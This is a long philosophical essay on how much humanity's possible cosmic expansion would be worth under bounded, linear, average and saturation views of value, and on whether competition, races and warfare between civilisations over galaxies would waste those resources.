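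These numbers also determine how much risk is worth taking. Forethought counts one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the second for certain. Suppose a civilisation can keep one flourishing solar system for certain, or take a 10% chance of twenty and a 90% chance of extinction. A linear view favours the gamble, which gives two solar systems on average. On the curve above, the safe option is better, at 50% of the ceiling compared with 9.5% for the gamble.

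### Whether one flourishing solar system is nearly enough

Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" limited to our solar system. A hundred billion people live there at any time, all happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose between many cultures, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. If value grows linearly with resources, this future has about one part in 10^22 of the possible value. It would then be right to give it up for a gamble that almost certainly ended in extinction, as long as the chance of filling the reachable universe was slightly better than one in 10^22.

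Many people find that impossible to accept, and some conclude that such a utopia must already be more than halfway to the ceiling. But people might also refuse the gamble out of loyalty to those now alive, since it would probably kill them all and few of them have personal goals that require another galaxy. A better test would involve only distant societies that nobody alive will ever see. Loyalty couldn't explain why someone preferred one such society for certain to a 10% chance of twenty.

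Anyone who thinks value has a low ceiling also has to explain why later lives count for less. If a trillion people have good lives and one more person has an equally good life, that life is worth as much to the person living it as any of the others are to theirs. A bounded view implies that it adds less value to the world than the first life did. The view also needs a scale at which returns start to fall, and it is hard to see a moral reason why that scale would be one solar system.

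A stronger argument supports having a ceiling on value somewhere. Imagine a gamble that gives a half chance of two flourishing galaxies, a quarter chance of four, an eighth chance of eight, and so on without end. Each prize adds one galaxy to the average, so the average is infinite. If value grows linearly with resources, the gamble is therefore better than any guaranteed future of finite size. The usual rules of rational choice, extended in a natural way to cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes, require value to be bounded. But a ceiling far above anything the reachable universe could provide would satisfy this requirement, so the argument gives no reason to stop at one galaxy.

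### A ceiling on the universe or on humanity's contribution

Forethought argues that a ceiling on value makes little practical difference if it applies to the universe as a whole. The universe is much larger than the part we can reach, and it may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and any smooth value curve is almost a straight line over a small enough range.

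If r in the same curve, r/(r + 1), also counts solar systems that belong to aliens, the value of filling more systems depends on how many the aliens have. If there are no aliens, filling all 10^22 reachable solar systems is worth only twice as much as filling one. If aliens elsewhere have a thousand flourishing solar systems, filling all the reachable ones is worth about a thousand times as much as filling one. If aliens have 10^25, it is worth 99.9% of 10^22 times as much, almost exactly what it would be if value grew linearly with resources.

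So someone with this view who believed that life existed only on Earth would have little reason to leave the solar system. Learning of distant civilisations that could never affect us would give them a very strong reason to expand, which seems strange.

An infinite universe would be a problem for both kinds of view, because the total value might already be at the ceiling or infinite, and adding another galaxy would not change it in either case. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* considers a theory in which the universe contains infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours. It concludes that one action can still be better than another, but that the aim of maximising total happiness would need technical changes.

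A ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Aliens would then be irrelevant, and a low ceiling would leave little reason to expand. But someone who follows this kind of view can choose an option that is clearly worse for the universe.

Suppose distant aliens are equally likely to have no flourishing solar systems or 10. One policy would create 10 more in either case, for a total of 10 or 20. Another would create 21 if the aliens have none and 1 if they have 10, for a total of 21 or 11. The second policy gives the universe better prospects, with even chances of 11 and 21 instead of 10 and 20. But if r counts only what humanity adds, the first policy scores 91% and the second 73%. Forethought treats results like this as a major problem for views that count only humanity's contribution.

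### Counting good and bad things separately

Anyone who thinks humanity's contribution has a low ceiling also has to decide how to count bad things. They can subtract the bad from the good and then apply the curve, or apply the curve to each and then subtract. Suppose one future has ten units of good and one of bad, while another has five units of good and no bad. Subtracting first gives 90% for the first future and 83% for the second. Applying the curve first gives 41% for the first (91% minus 50%) and 83% for the second, so the second future now ranks higher.

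Forethought finds the separate method more natural, but it makes the view extremely demanding. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10^22 solar systems, and one of them is as bad as the others are good. The good is almost at its maximum, but the one bad solar system subtracts 50% of that maximum. The total is just under half the maximum, which is slightly less than the value of a single flawless solar system.

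On this view, expansion can do harm even when almost everything goes well. If a millionth of what the civilisation creates turns out badly, value on this curve peaks at about 1,000 solar systems. It falls to half the maximum at a million solar systems, and almost to zero once the civilisation has filled a galaxy, because the good levels off long before the bad does. If the badness of suffering has no limit, the total eventually becomes negative. A ceiling on good things could therefore give a civilisation a reason to refuse some extra territory, rather than leaving it indifferent.

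Subtracting bad from good first avoids this result but has its own strange implication. If good and bad exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, that future would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great one. Forethought doubts that such a small change could matter so much. It concludes that on most plausible views only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, because some views require using nearly everything well and others require that there be almost nothing bad.

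Someone unsure which view is right must combine them, and the result depends heavily on the method. Forethought first considers setting extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1 on every view, then averaging. If common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views, its average value is about 0.53 given equal confidence in all three. A civilisation using this method would give up the utopia only for a greater than 53% chance of the best future.

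Forethought objects that this method makes the influence of linear views depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was far larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have reduced the influence of linear views on choices at familiar scales by a factor of more than a billion. It seems absurd that someone should care less about quantity after learning there is more to gain. The alternatives Forethought finds more plausible give linear views more influence, though it does not firmly conclude which method is right.

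### Average welfare and lives that exist anyway

Some views don't add up the value of each life. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare, and variable value views let each extra life add less value than the one before. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that both can behave almost like additive views if a large enough population exists whatever we do.

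Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. They can either double their own welfare to 2 or create a trillion new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, doubling gives an average welfare of 2, and creating new people gives just under 1.5. Average utilitarianism therefore favours doubling, however many new people they could create.

If we also count 10^20 past animals with an average welfare of 0, doubling brings the overall average to 2×10^-10, while creating the new people brings it to about 1.5×10^-8, roughly 75 times as high. When the background population is this large, every new life with welfare above the background average raises the overall average, and the increase is almost proportional to the number of new lives.

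Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6×10^17 wild mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5×10^20 vertebrates over the past 500 million years. Both numbers far exceed today's human population but are far smaller than the 10^52 future lives in an estimate by Bostrom that they cite. They find that if the future population is much larger than the background population, the importance of securing it depends on the size of the background and hardly at all on the size of the future population.

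Past animals could therefore make an average utilitarian care a great deal about human survival, but hardly at all about whether survivors fill one galaxy or a billion. For the number of galaxies to matter, the background population would have to be larger than the civilisation. Tarsney and Thomas think it might be, because the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part within reach. If advanced civilisations arise in many places, more than 99% of them should be out of reach. Nobody knows whether other advanced civilisations exist, and Tarsney and Thomas call this part of their argument entirely speculative.

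An average utilitarian could avoid the problem by counting only lives in the part of the universe that an action can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. Counting this way can also make two people with identical values and information work against each other, because someone who acts later counts a different set of lives.

But counting everyone leaves average utilitarians open to manipulation. Suppose everybody in the Milky Way cares about average welfare and everybody in Andromeda cares about total welfare. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of small animals with welfare close to zero and send evidence of them to the Milky Way. The Milky Way's inhabitants would then have to act as if they cared about total welfare too.

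Under average utilitarianism, value can also grow linearly with resources without any background population. If one mind's welfare could keep rising in proportion to its resources, perhaps because they let it live longer, giving it more galaxies would raise average welfare proportionally.

### Goals that modest resources can satisfy

Even if value as a whole has no ceiling, some goals need only a fixed amount of resources, so they become easy to satisfy as the economy grows. For example, giving everyone alive in 2017 an income of $40,000 a year would have taken more than the whole world's output, but it would take only about 5% of the output of an economy 50 to 75 times as large. Other goals, such as creating as many happy lives as possible, have no natural end.

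Many ordinary wishes are easily satisfied. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten people's lives. For someone with goals like these, going from no resources to a tiny share matters much more than going from a small share to a large one. One galaxy is only a 20-billionth of what is within reach, but it could meet the needs of everyone alive today many times over.

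Even weak concerns can have a large effect once resources are plentiful. For example, a government that cares mainly about cheap food and only slightly about animals might allow factory farming while the country is poor. Once the country is rich enough that the extra cost of treating animals well is trivial, even slight concern would be enough for a ban. With billions of galaxies available, whether any of the owners hold such a concern matters more than how strongly they hold it.

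The two kinds of goal can sound similar. "Everyone should have a good life" is easy to satisfy if it covers only people who already exist, but it has no limit if it is also a reason to create more people. An owner with modest goals might also want a reserve in case of danger, but each addition to it would normally be less useful than the last.

### Whether an identical copy adds anything

On a linear view, sameness may even be desirable. Forethought argues that if each region contributes independently to the total, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be a whole planet with a long history, or a brief moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. Finding it could matter more than acquiring territory, because the best uses of matter may be far more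 valuable than typical ones. If one use is a hundred times as valuable as another, a galaxy devoted to the first is worth a hundred devoted to the second.

Copying would also take few resources. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines programmers who can simulate human lives on isolated computers. They could run one person's life, Alice's, many times, either at once or in succession, or they could run the lives of many different people. Repeating Alice's life would need only one brain scan, and any work to make the simulation more efficient would benefit every copy. If a repeated life is as valuable as a new one, the programmers should therefore repeat Alice's. Kent asks whether N identical lives are worth about N times as much as one, or about the same as one.

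Two brains in exactly the same conscious state might have two experiences or only one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that there are two. If there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the copy's pain would be no reason against making it. Torturing a person would also be less wrong if an exact duplicate of the victim's brain state existed far away, which seems very hard to believe.

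Bostrom adds that the universe may be infinite, in which case chance alone would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If duplicates didn't count, nobody could cause pain or pleasure, because every experience would already exist.

His other argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the background radiation at 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments would read 3.1 K, but they would be rare if the true temperature were 2.7 K, which is why a reading of 2.7 K is good evidence for that temperature. If identical experiences counted only once, the two readings would be equally common among experiences, and this explanation would fail.

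The philosopher Arnold Zuboff takes the opposite view. He imagines two identical brains, with identical inputs, on opposite sides of an operating table. Surgeons swap the brains piece by piece until all their matter has changed places, yet neither person seems to move across the table at any point. Zuboff infers that each person was on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that we can just as easily describe the case as two separate experiences throughout, however we decide which brain is which.

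Bostrom seems right about the number of experiences, but that number doesn't depend on the amount of matter alone. He imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. Drawing an imaginary line along the middle of each wire changes nothing, but separating the two halves of every wire with insulation creates two computers that could respond differently to different inputs, and so two experiences. By this reasoning, a civilisation that used a second galaxy to run the same minds on thicker wires would gain no additional experiences.

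Even if a copy is a second experience, it may add less value than the first. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) considers theories on which welfare consists of fulfilling one's goals and commitments. It argues that copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so the interests at stake don't grow in proportion to the number of copies. Once the copies' experiences and commitments diverge, deleting one can cause a real loss. The paper accepts that theories based on the capacity to feel may count every copy.

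*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes a formula that divides the credit for any piece of information among everyone who carries it. If a thousand identical minds each have a wellbeing of 1, each gets a thousandth of the credit for their shared pattern, and they count for 1 in total. Hendrycks compares them to the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, of which 999 could be destroyed without losing the play.

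The comparison fits knowledge and art better than it fits feelings, because a play doesn't experience anything. If each of the thousand minds were in agony, with a wellbeing of −1, the formula would also give a total of −1, no worse than one mind in agony. Bostrom's example of the copied brain in pain is a strong reason to reject that result. The formula may still describe what an agent wants to preserve of itself, which is Hendrycks's main purpose, but it is less convincing as a measure of how good or bad a world is for everyone in it.

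Extra copies of *Hamlet* are also useful as insurance, but each new copy soon adds very little. If each copy had an independent 50% chance of surviving, ten would give a 99.9% chance that at least one did. A civilisation that only wanted its culture to last would have good reason to settle several separate galaxies, but not a billion.

### Value that saturates with similarity

If an exact copy added nothing, it would be odd for a copy with one trivial difference to add full value. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill presents a theory, developed with Christian Tarsney, in which a copy's added value rises gradually as it becomes more different. He explains in a reply to critics, *The Saturation View some responses*, that the value of a life or experience depends on how good it is and on how many similar ones already exist. Each near-duplicate adds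 less than the one before, and their combined value approaches a limit.

*The Reified Referent*, a critical post, illustrates the saturation view with two worlds that have the same total welfare. In one, people lead many different kinds of excellent life. In the other, everyone is a copy of the person with the best life. A view that only adds up welfare ranks the two worlds equally, while the saturation view ranks the varied one higher.

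Forethought pictures the possible kinds of experience as a landscape, and each life as lighting up part of it. The landscape is finite, so the total achievable value is finite too, and a tiny chance of an enormous prize can't outweigh everything else. The theory also avoids what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Barely good lives can light up only a small corner of the landscape, however many there are.

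On this view, how much value another galaxy would add depends on which lives count as similar. Suppose lives can differ in k independent yes-or-no ways that matter, which gives 2^k kinds of life. Bostrom's figure of 10^58 simulated lives for the reachable universe is about 5×10^47 per galaxy. If k is below about 158, one galaxy could contain an example of every kind, and other galaxies would add only near-duplicates. If k is above about 193, the whole reachable universe couldn't contain every kind, and value might keep growing almost in proportion to the number of galaxies.

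Each extra difference doubles the number of kinds, so few values of k fall between these two cases. A judgement about how finely to distinguish lives could therefore make distant galaxies almost worthless or almost as valuable as the first.

One commenter on Forethought's newsletter doubts that value should have a fixed limit, and asks why it couldn't grow with the logarithm of the number of similar lives, which rises more and more slowly but never stops. The commenter also argues that a new happy person makes the world better however many similar people exist. With logarithmic growth, going from one galaxy to 20 billion would add about ten times as much value as going from one to ten. But with no limit, a large enough number of barely good lives could again outweigh a utopia.

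Critics also object that the saturation view makes the value of our lives depend on people we can never meet. If enough distant aliens had lives like ours, another such life here would add very little. Distant aliens also matter under bounded views of the whole universe, but they make expansion look more worthwhile compared with staying at home. Under the saturation view, they could remove much of the reason to expand.

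Valuing variety could also cause suffering. *The Reified Referent* warns that it may widen the gap between the best and worst experiences. Anyone who discounts repeated happiness must also decide whether to discount repeated suffering, and Bostrom's example suggests they shouldn't. But if the value of happy copies levels off while every suffering copy counts in full, a civilisation that expands by copying itself could eventually do more harm than good.

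### Uniform matter and varied lives

A civilisation could be both large and varied, because a uniform environment can hold very different inhabitants, as it does with plankton. But variety would take more design work than copying, as Kent's example shows, so a civilisation in a hurry might fill space with copies of one successful design. Forethought lists this as one way a future of happy people could lose almost all its value, if diversity is important.

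The civilisation could keep settlements that have lost contact from repeating one another by assigning each a different starting plan or letting each choose one at random. Few random choices would match if there were far more possible kinds of society than settlements.

Someone who wants something to be unique has a harder problem than someone who wants variety. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* gives the example of an art collector who values a painting because nothing else in the world is like it. In the infinite universe the paper describes, exact copies of the painting and of our civilisation exist elsewhere. The paper questions whether a painting has to be the only one of its kind in the entire universe to matter. It seems more reasonable to value variety within the region one can affect, but doing so means giving up judging the universe as a whole.

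### Settlements that can never contact home

If probes travel at 0.9c, 85% of the galaxies they settle could never send a signal home. Those galaxies are useless for goals that concern only home, but people often care about others they will never meet. In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson compares the settlers to distant descendants. Parents may have children partly for support in old age, but nobody expects help from a great-great-great-grandchild. Many people still want their descendants to live well and inherit a better world. Olson suggests that settlements beyond contact might even be the most important part of humanity's legacy.

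If welfare counts equally wherever it occurs, this seems right. The founders would never hear from the settlers, but would still affect the settlers' lives by deciding whether to send the probes and what the probes will build. On a linear view, leaving these settlements out would lose most of the value within reach.

One objection is that founders have special reasons to care about people who share their history or way of life. On Hendrycks's account, an agent's concern for others depends on how much of its own pattern they carry, and that connection tends to weaken as information is copied many times. Settlers who had changed for billions of years might then matter little more to the founders than aliens would. The settlements would be less valuable to the founders, but the settlers' lives would be just as valuable to the settlers themselves.

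A more serious objection is that nobody at home could find out if a settlement had gone wrong, or do anything to help. Parents can't check on their distant descendants either, but those descendants will usually have neighbours who could intervene. A settlement that ended up alone in its group of galaxies might have none. If its inhabitants created terrible suffering, that suffering could continue for as long as their energy lasted.

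How much this risk matters depends on how we weigh good and bad. Suppose one unreachable settlement in a thousand turned out as badly as the others turned out well. On a linear view that weighs good and bad equally, founding all thousand would still achieve 99.8% of the value of a perfect outcome. But if the value of good things approaches a low ceiling and bad things count separately, the first few successful settlements would provide nearly all the benefit, while each further launch would add to the expected harm. Someone with that view should be far more sure of the settlers' aims before launching, or should settle only galaxies close enough for help to reach.

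## Judging whether the resources are worth competing for

A galaxy can be worth having but not worth fighting over. Its value to an owner depends on how the owner would use it. Whether it is worth fighting over also depends on what resources the fight would use up, who would probably win, and what the rival would do with the galaxy.

### What a contest uses up

Economists often model a fight as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Jones's model of Hex players follows the same rule, with computation in place of spending. Suppose two equal rivals want a prize worth V to each of them. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect

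V × x/(x + y) − x

An extra unit of spending raises the expected prize by V × y/(x + y)^2, so each side gains by spending more until that increase falls to 1. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1 and each spends V/4. Together they use up half the value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect a net gain of V/2 − V/4, or a quarter of the prize.

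Competition wastes more of the prize as the number of rivals grows. When n rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends (n − 1)V/n^2, so ten rivals together use up 90% of its value. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that if rivals move one after another, even a few can use up almost all of it, and that when there are more than two, the first to move has an advantage.

In the simple model, the share of the prize lost is the same whether the prize is a village or a billion galaxies. This assumes that each unit of effort costs as much as the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) also examines the case where cost rises with the square of effort, and there the share lost grows with the prize and can exceed 100%. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue that conflict costs real economies considerably more than do the inefficiencies economists have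 traditionally measured.

Two groups racing to leave the same solar system couldn't use a quarter of 20 billion galaxies to compete, because they wouldn't own them yet. In the model, each group would put everything it had into the race. That would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but it would use up only a tiny part of the resources at stake. The total loss would depend mainly on whether the winners kept using up galaxies to win more.

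The prize is also usually smaller than the full value of the galaxies, because a rival would put them to some good use too. If each side thinks the other would use them 80% as well as it would, winning gains only the remaining 20%. Each would then spend 5% of the galaxies' value on competing, so together they would lose 10% instead of half. But if the rival would fill the galaxies with suffering, preventing that could be worth more than anything the winner would do with them.

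### What an agreement could save

If the rivals instead divide the galaxies evenly, a civilisation that values resources linearly gets half of what it wanted, twice what it could expect from the contest. It should accept any share above a quarter.

If a civilisation already has one galaxy and value rises with the natural logarithm of the number it holds, going from one galaxy to 20 billion adds 23.7 units of value, and going from one to 10 billion adds 23.0. An even split therefore loses only about 3% of the possible gain. This civilisation would be as happy with about 141,000 galaxies for certain as with a coin toss between all 20 billion and the one it started with.

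Such modest aims leave plenty of room for a deal, though not necessarily an equal one. A rival that values galaxies linearly could offer 1% of them and keep the rest. The modest civilisation would get 81% of its possible gain, and both would do much better than in an all-or-nothing fight with even odds.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) uses similar reasoning to argue that abundance should make people more willing to agree. Suppose two parties each start with half of all resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it started with. But if the total grows a thousandfold, even a party that gets only 10% ends up with 200 times what it started with.

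The greedy party has 1,800 times its original wealth in that case, compared with 1,000 times under an even split. On a logarithmic scale, its gain is only 8.5% larger. An 8% risk of failing and ending up no richer than at the start would cancel the advantage. Drexler concludes that the best policy is to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to everyone.

The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that this works only if people choose between the outcomes before the expansion happens. Afterwards, a party with half of everything could still double its holdings by taking the other half, and on a logarithmic scale that doubling is worth as much as any earlier one. Abundance also does little to satisfy someone who wants power over others, and nobody will happily accept the smaller share if a richer neighbour could use its wealth to attack.

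In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas give three reasons to prefer settlement to open conflict: conflict is destructive, its outcome is uncertain, and the parties' resources may be worth more combined. The third reason is weaker if space is much the same everywhere, because identical regions have few raw materials worth trading. The other two apply fully to conflict over galaxies, and the uncertainty matters most to a civilisation with modest aims.

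### How sameness turns rivalry into a race

Groups can more easily agree on how to divide space if it is much the same everywhere. With no strategic galaxies to argue over, two groups from the same star could each take half the sky.

Making sure everyone kept to the agreement would be much harder. If one side secretly sent probes into the other's half, the victim might not find out for billions of years. The two groups would need to inspect each other's probes before launch, or build the border into the probes' instructions.

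Without an agreement, civilisations would race for resources. Identical galaxies still differ in how soon a civilisation can reach them, and whoever arrives first can start building defences. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that setting off for the target immediately isn't always best. In one example, a group launches immediately at 0.83c towards a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can manage only 0.55c, which would take about 360 years. But if the rival first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to gather resources for at least 7 years but no more than 40, because a longer wait gives the first group too great a lead.

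The first group could have used the same strategy, so Sandberg calls its immediate launch a mistake. If both sides play well and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send a faster probe to every target. The weaker side might do better by hiding its launches or concentrating on a few targets. Uniform space helps the weaker side because any unclaimed galaxy will do and the stronger side can't tell which ones to protect.

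Dust and radiation eventually limit how fast a probe can go. Once both sides reach that limit, more energy can't make their probes faster, but sending more probes can still improve a side's chance of winning. This brings back the wasteful contest in which each side's chance depends on its share of the total resources used.

### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

Arriving first matters much less if somebody else can take the galaxy later. Rob Wiblin, in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents an analysis by Millidge of a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side controls its entire galaxy and has the best technology known physics allows. The attacker has three main options.

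The first is to fire lasers, which arrive without warning because nothing travels faster than light. If collectors around a huge number of stars aimed at the same place, they might deliver 10^35 watts. That is less than 1% of the galaxy's starlight, but in about two milliseconds it would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart.

The difficulty is aiming the beam, because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The positions of stars and planets are easy to predict over that time, but a free-floating habitat that had changed its speed by one kilometre per second could be 17 light-years from where the attacker expected it. If the attacker widened the beam to cover every place the habitat might be, the beam would deliver about a thousandth as much power per square metre as sunlight does at the Earth.

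The second option is to throw objects at close to the speed of light. These can find and steer towards their targets as they approach. But a defender who sees a launch from Andromeda at 0.9c has about 280,000 years to prepare. Even if the defender notices the object only when it is a light-hour away, the defender has 4,000 seconds to respond, and a sideways push of 25 metres per second would make it miss by 100 kilometres.

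The last option is an invasion, which is probably the worst way to start a war. The ships have to slow down, and anything that slows them is likely to be visible for thousands of years. They would then be alone in a galaxy full of enemy factories. Late in a war, after bombardment had damaged the defender's sensors, self-replicating probes might still get through and build weapons inside the defender's galaxy.

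Wiblin concludes that a well-prepared defender has a strong advantage. The defender should move most of its people and machines away from stars, scatter them among billions of habitats that change course at random, and keep enough weapons hidden to strike back. An attacker would probably use up more resources than it could hope to capture.

### Doubts about the defender's advantage

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous physics critique, accepts the general conclusion but disputes several of the steps. One objection is that laser beams spread out. The radius of the spot a beam makes is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the emitter. Focusing an infrared beam from Andromeda onto a spot 300 kilometres in radius would take an emitter almost 100 million kilometres wide, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

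Emitters 10,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot about three million kilometres in radius. That would make lasers much weaker against small targets, but at 10^35 watts, the part of the beam that hit the Earth would still deliver enough energy to destroy it in about eight minutes.

Another objection in the critique is that pushing a billion-kilogram object off course would take about 10^20 joules, which is too much to call a nudge. But at 0.9c, the object has about 10^26 joules of kinetic energy. The attacker would have spent at least a million times as much energy launching it as the defender needed to deflect it, so the defender keeps most of the advantage. A swarm of small objects with their own thrusters and decoys would be harder to stop.

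A more serious weakness is the assumption that the two sides are equal. A civilisation with a thousand galaxies might overwhelm one with a single galaxy even if every attack were inefficient. Surprise could also decide a war against a civilisation that still had most of its industry around stars.

A civilisation that scatters to be ready for war has to give up the dense centres in which a large mind could think quickly, even if no war comes. It could still have plenty of matter and energy, but communication delays would make it harder for the civilisation to use them as a single agent.

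The defender's advantage also shrinks at short range. Between stars ten light-years apart, the attacker's information is about 20 years old when the beam arrives. A habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second would by then be only about four Earth–Sun distances from where the attacker expected it. Wars between neighbouring stars, or between factions in one solar system, could therefore be much more evenly balanced than wars between galaxies.

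No amount of preparation would protect against some possible weapons. Physicists have considered vacuum decay, in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could cause it. One commentator who puts the chance that defence wins out at about 80% also guesses there is a 40% chance that something like vacuum decay is possible. Such a weapon would be useless for conquest because it would leave nothing to capture, but it could make threats very effective.

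### What follows if defence is easy

If defenders do have a large advantage, the first civilisation to settle a galaxy will probably keep it. Wiblin expects this outcome, and thinks there would be very little incentive for conquest afterwards. Competition would then mainly be a race to settle first, though two groups that reached a galaxy at about the same time might still fight over it.

Sandberg gives another reason why conquest wouldn't be worthwhile. A defender that can convert matter into energy could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. This might deter an invader that wanted the resources for itself, but not one that only wanted to stop the defender from using them.

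Secure borders are good for peace, but they also protect cruel owners. If a settlement in a distant galaxy started torturing its inhabitants, its neighbours might be unable to stop it with a reasonable amount of resources. Easy defence therefore makes it more important who settles a galaxy first.

### Rivals who burn what they win

A race for cosmic resources could use up much of them before anyone enjoyed them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled systems, so each system goes to whoever lands a probe there first. The settlers have varied aims, and the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to dominate its leading edge.

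If each settlement at the edge sends out probes that start two new settlements on average, some settlers could leave earlier or fly faster, accept fewer successes, and still not die out. They would pull ahead and become the new edge. This continues until an average of only one probe from each settlement succeeds, since settlers with fewer successes than that would die out. All the growth at each star then goes into replacing probes lost on the way to the next.

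If one ordinary probe in a trillion survived the trip, tougher probes with half the rate of losses per light-year would survive one time in a million. It would then be worth these settlers spending up to a million times as many resources on each tougher probe.

Settlers who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting societies. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, since the settlers wouldn't stop for resources that take a long time to develop.

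Longer trips would limit how far this could go. Hanson's settlers make short trips, so faster variants have many generations in which to take over. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an alternative in which one solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, leaving almost no time for selection between galaxies. But if probes travelled in hops of five million light-years to avoid losing speed, it would take about 3,000 generations to reach the edge of the reachable universe, and wasteful variants would have more chances to appear.

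Sandberg also doubts that launching faster probes would use up much of the universe, because dust and radiation soon limit how fast probes can go. He considers an extreme speed at which even the faint background radiation would start to damage a probe. Launching at that speed would take about 100 million times as much energy as launching at 0.87c. A single solar system could power the slower launch, so 100 million solar systems, a small part of one galaxy, could power the faster one.

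He still thinks conflict could waste a lot by making civilisations use their resources early. If a joule can power up to 10^30 times as much computation once the universe has cooled, a civilisation that burned its fuel now to stay ahead of a rival could lose nearly all the computation that fuel could have powered.

### Whether patient settlers can keep up

Settlers who want to create good lives could copy the wasteful settlers, building probes just as quickly and postponing everything else until there were no more galaxies to win. They could then use whatever resources were left for the lives they wanted to create, while their rivals would have no further use for their own share.

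The patient settlers' probes would need a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall about a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Small differences in launch dates and routes would matter much more. The reachable universe is finite, so the gap can't keep growing until it is decisive, as it would in an endless universe.

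Patient settlers would also have good reason to stop wasting resources on speed before they finish expanding. Burning a star to go faster is most useful early on, when a small lead could win many galaxies. Near the edge of the reachable universe, settlers would have nowhere further to go, so they could devote the last galaxies entirely to worthwhile uses.

The argument requires probes that can wait for billions of years without changing their aims. Patience is easier to build into a machine than to find in a person, but the probes' aims could still drift as they learned. Patient settlers must also be able to keep the resources they acquire. If defence were difficult, they might have to put all their resources into weapons for as long as their rivals did.

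In a later paper, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that how our descendants treat their surroundings will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they agree on rules before they begin expanding, the expansion may never become uncontrolled.

### Rivals who want only to expand

Agreement works best when both sides want to avoid wasting fuel. A civilisation that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to create happy people would both prefer to save fuel, since each could use it later. They could agree to slow down and divide the fuel they save.

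A rival that values expansion for its own sake has no later use for the resources it gathers. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and an offer to save fuel wouldn't interest it. A better civilisation that copied this rival would give up the resources it wanted to use.

It might still agree to a border. Fighting over one galaxy uses up resources that could help it reach others, so it could prefer a secure half of the sky to a war. It would then burn its half while its neighbour made better use of the other half.

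Rivals could have other advantages that decent settlers couldn't copy. They might be willing to lie or break promises, or to use a strategy that causes enormous suffering. They might not care whether their successors kept the same values, which would save them the trouble of checking. A civilisation that stopped to think about where it was going could also fall behind one that launched at once.

An authority strong enough to stop expansionist rivals from appearing or becoming powerful would also be dangerous, since it could turn into a tyranny or prevent useful experiments. And preventing dangerous expansion at home would not protect against expansionist aliens.

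How much of this power is necessary depends largely on how easy defence is. If a modest civilisation can easily protect its galaxies, it can live beside an expansionist neighbour and lose only the galaxies that neighbour takes. The commentator who is 80% confident that defence has the advantage estimates that letting such rivals expand freely would lose about 20% of the value in expectation. That estimate seems optimistic if an expansionist rival could take most of the galaxies before anybody else launched, because easy defence would then protect the rival's lead.

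A world of expansionists might also contain something of value. They would need to be intelligent to build spacecraft and solve new problems, and perhaps any mind that can do that is conscious. But nobody knows whether this is true, and conscious beings in permanent competition could easily have miserable lives.

### Security against aliens

If defence is easy, a civilisation doesn't need billions of galaxies to be safe. One galaxy with scattered habitats and good sensors might be enough. Further galaxies could provide backups and early warning, but each would add less security than the one before. If defence is hard, security is a much stronger reason to expand, because a rival with more galaxies could overwhelm one with fewer.

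The distance to the nearest rivals also matters. Sandberg models civilisations that arise at random and expand until they meet. A civilisation would probably find nearby galaxies unclaimed, but there are few of them, and very distant ones would probably already be taken. He therefore recommends concentrating on galaxies around the distance at which civilisations typically meet. If that distance is beyond the edge of the reachable universe, there is no need to race aliens, and waiting loses only the small share of galaxies that the expansion of the universe puts out of reach each year.

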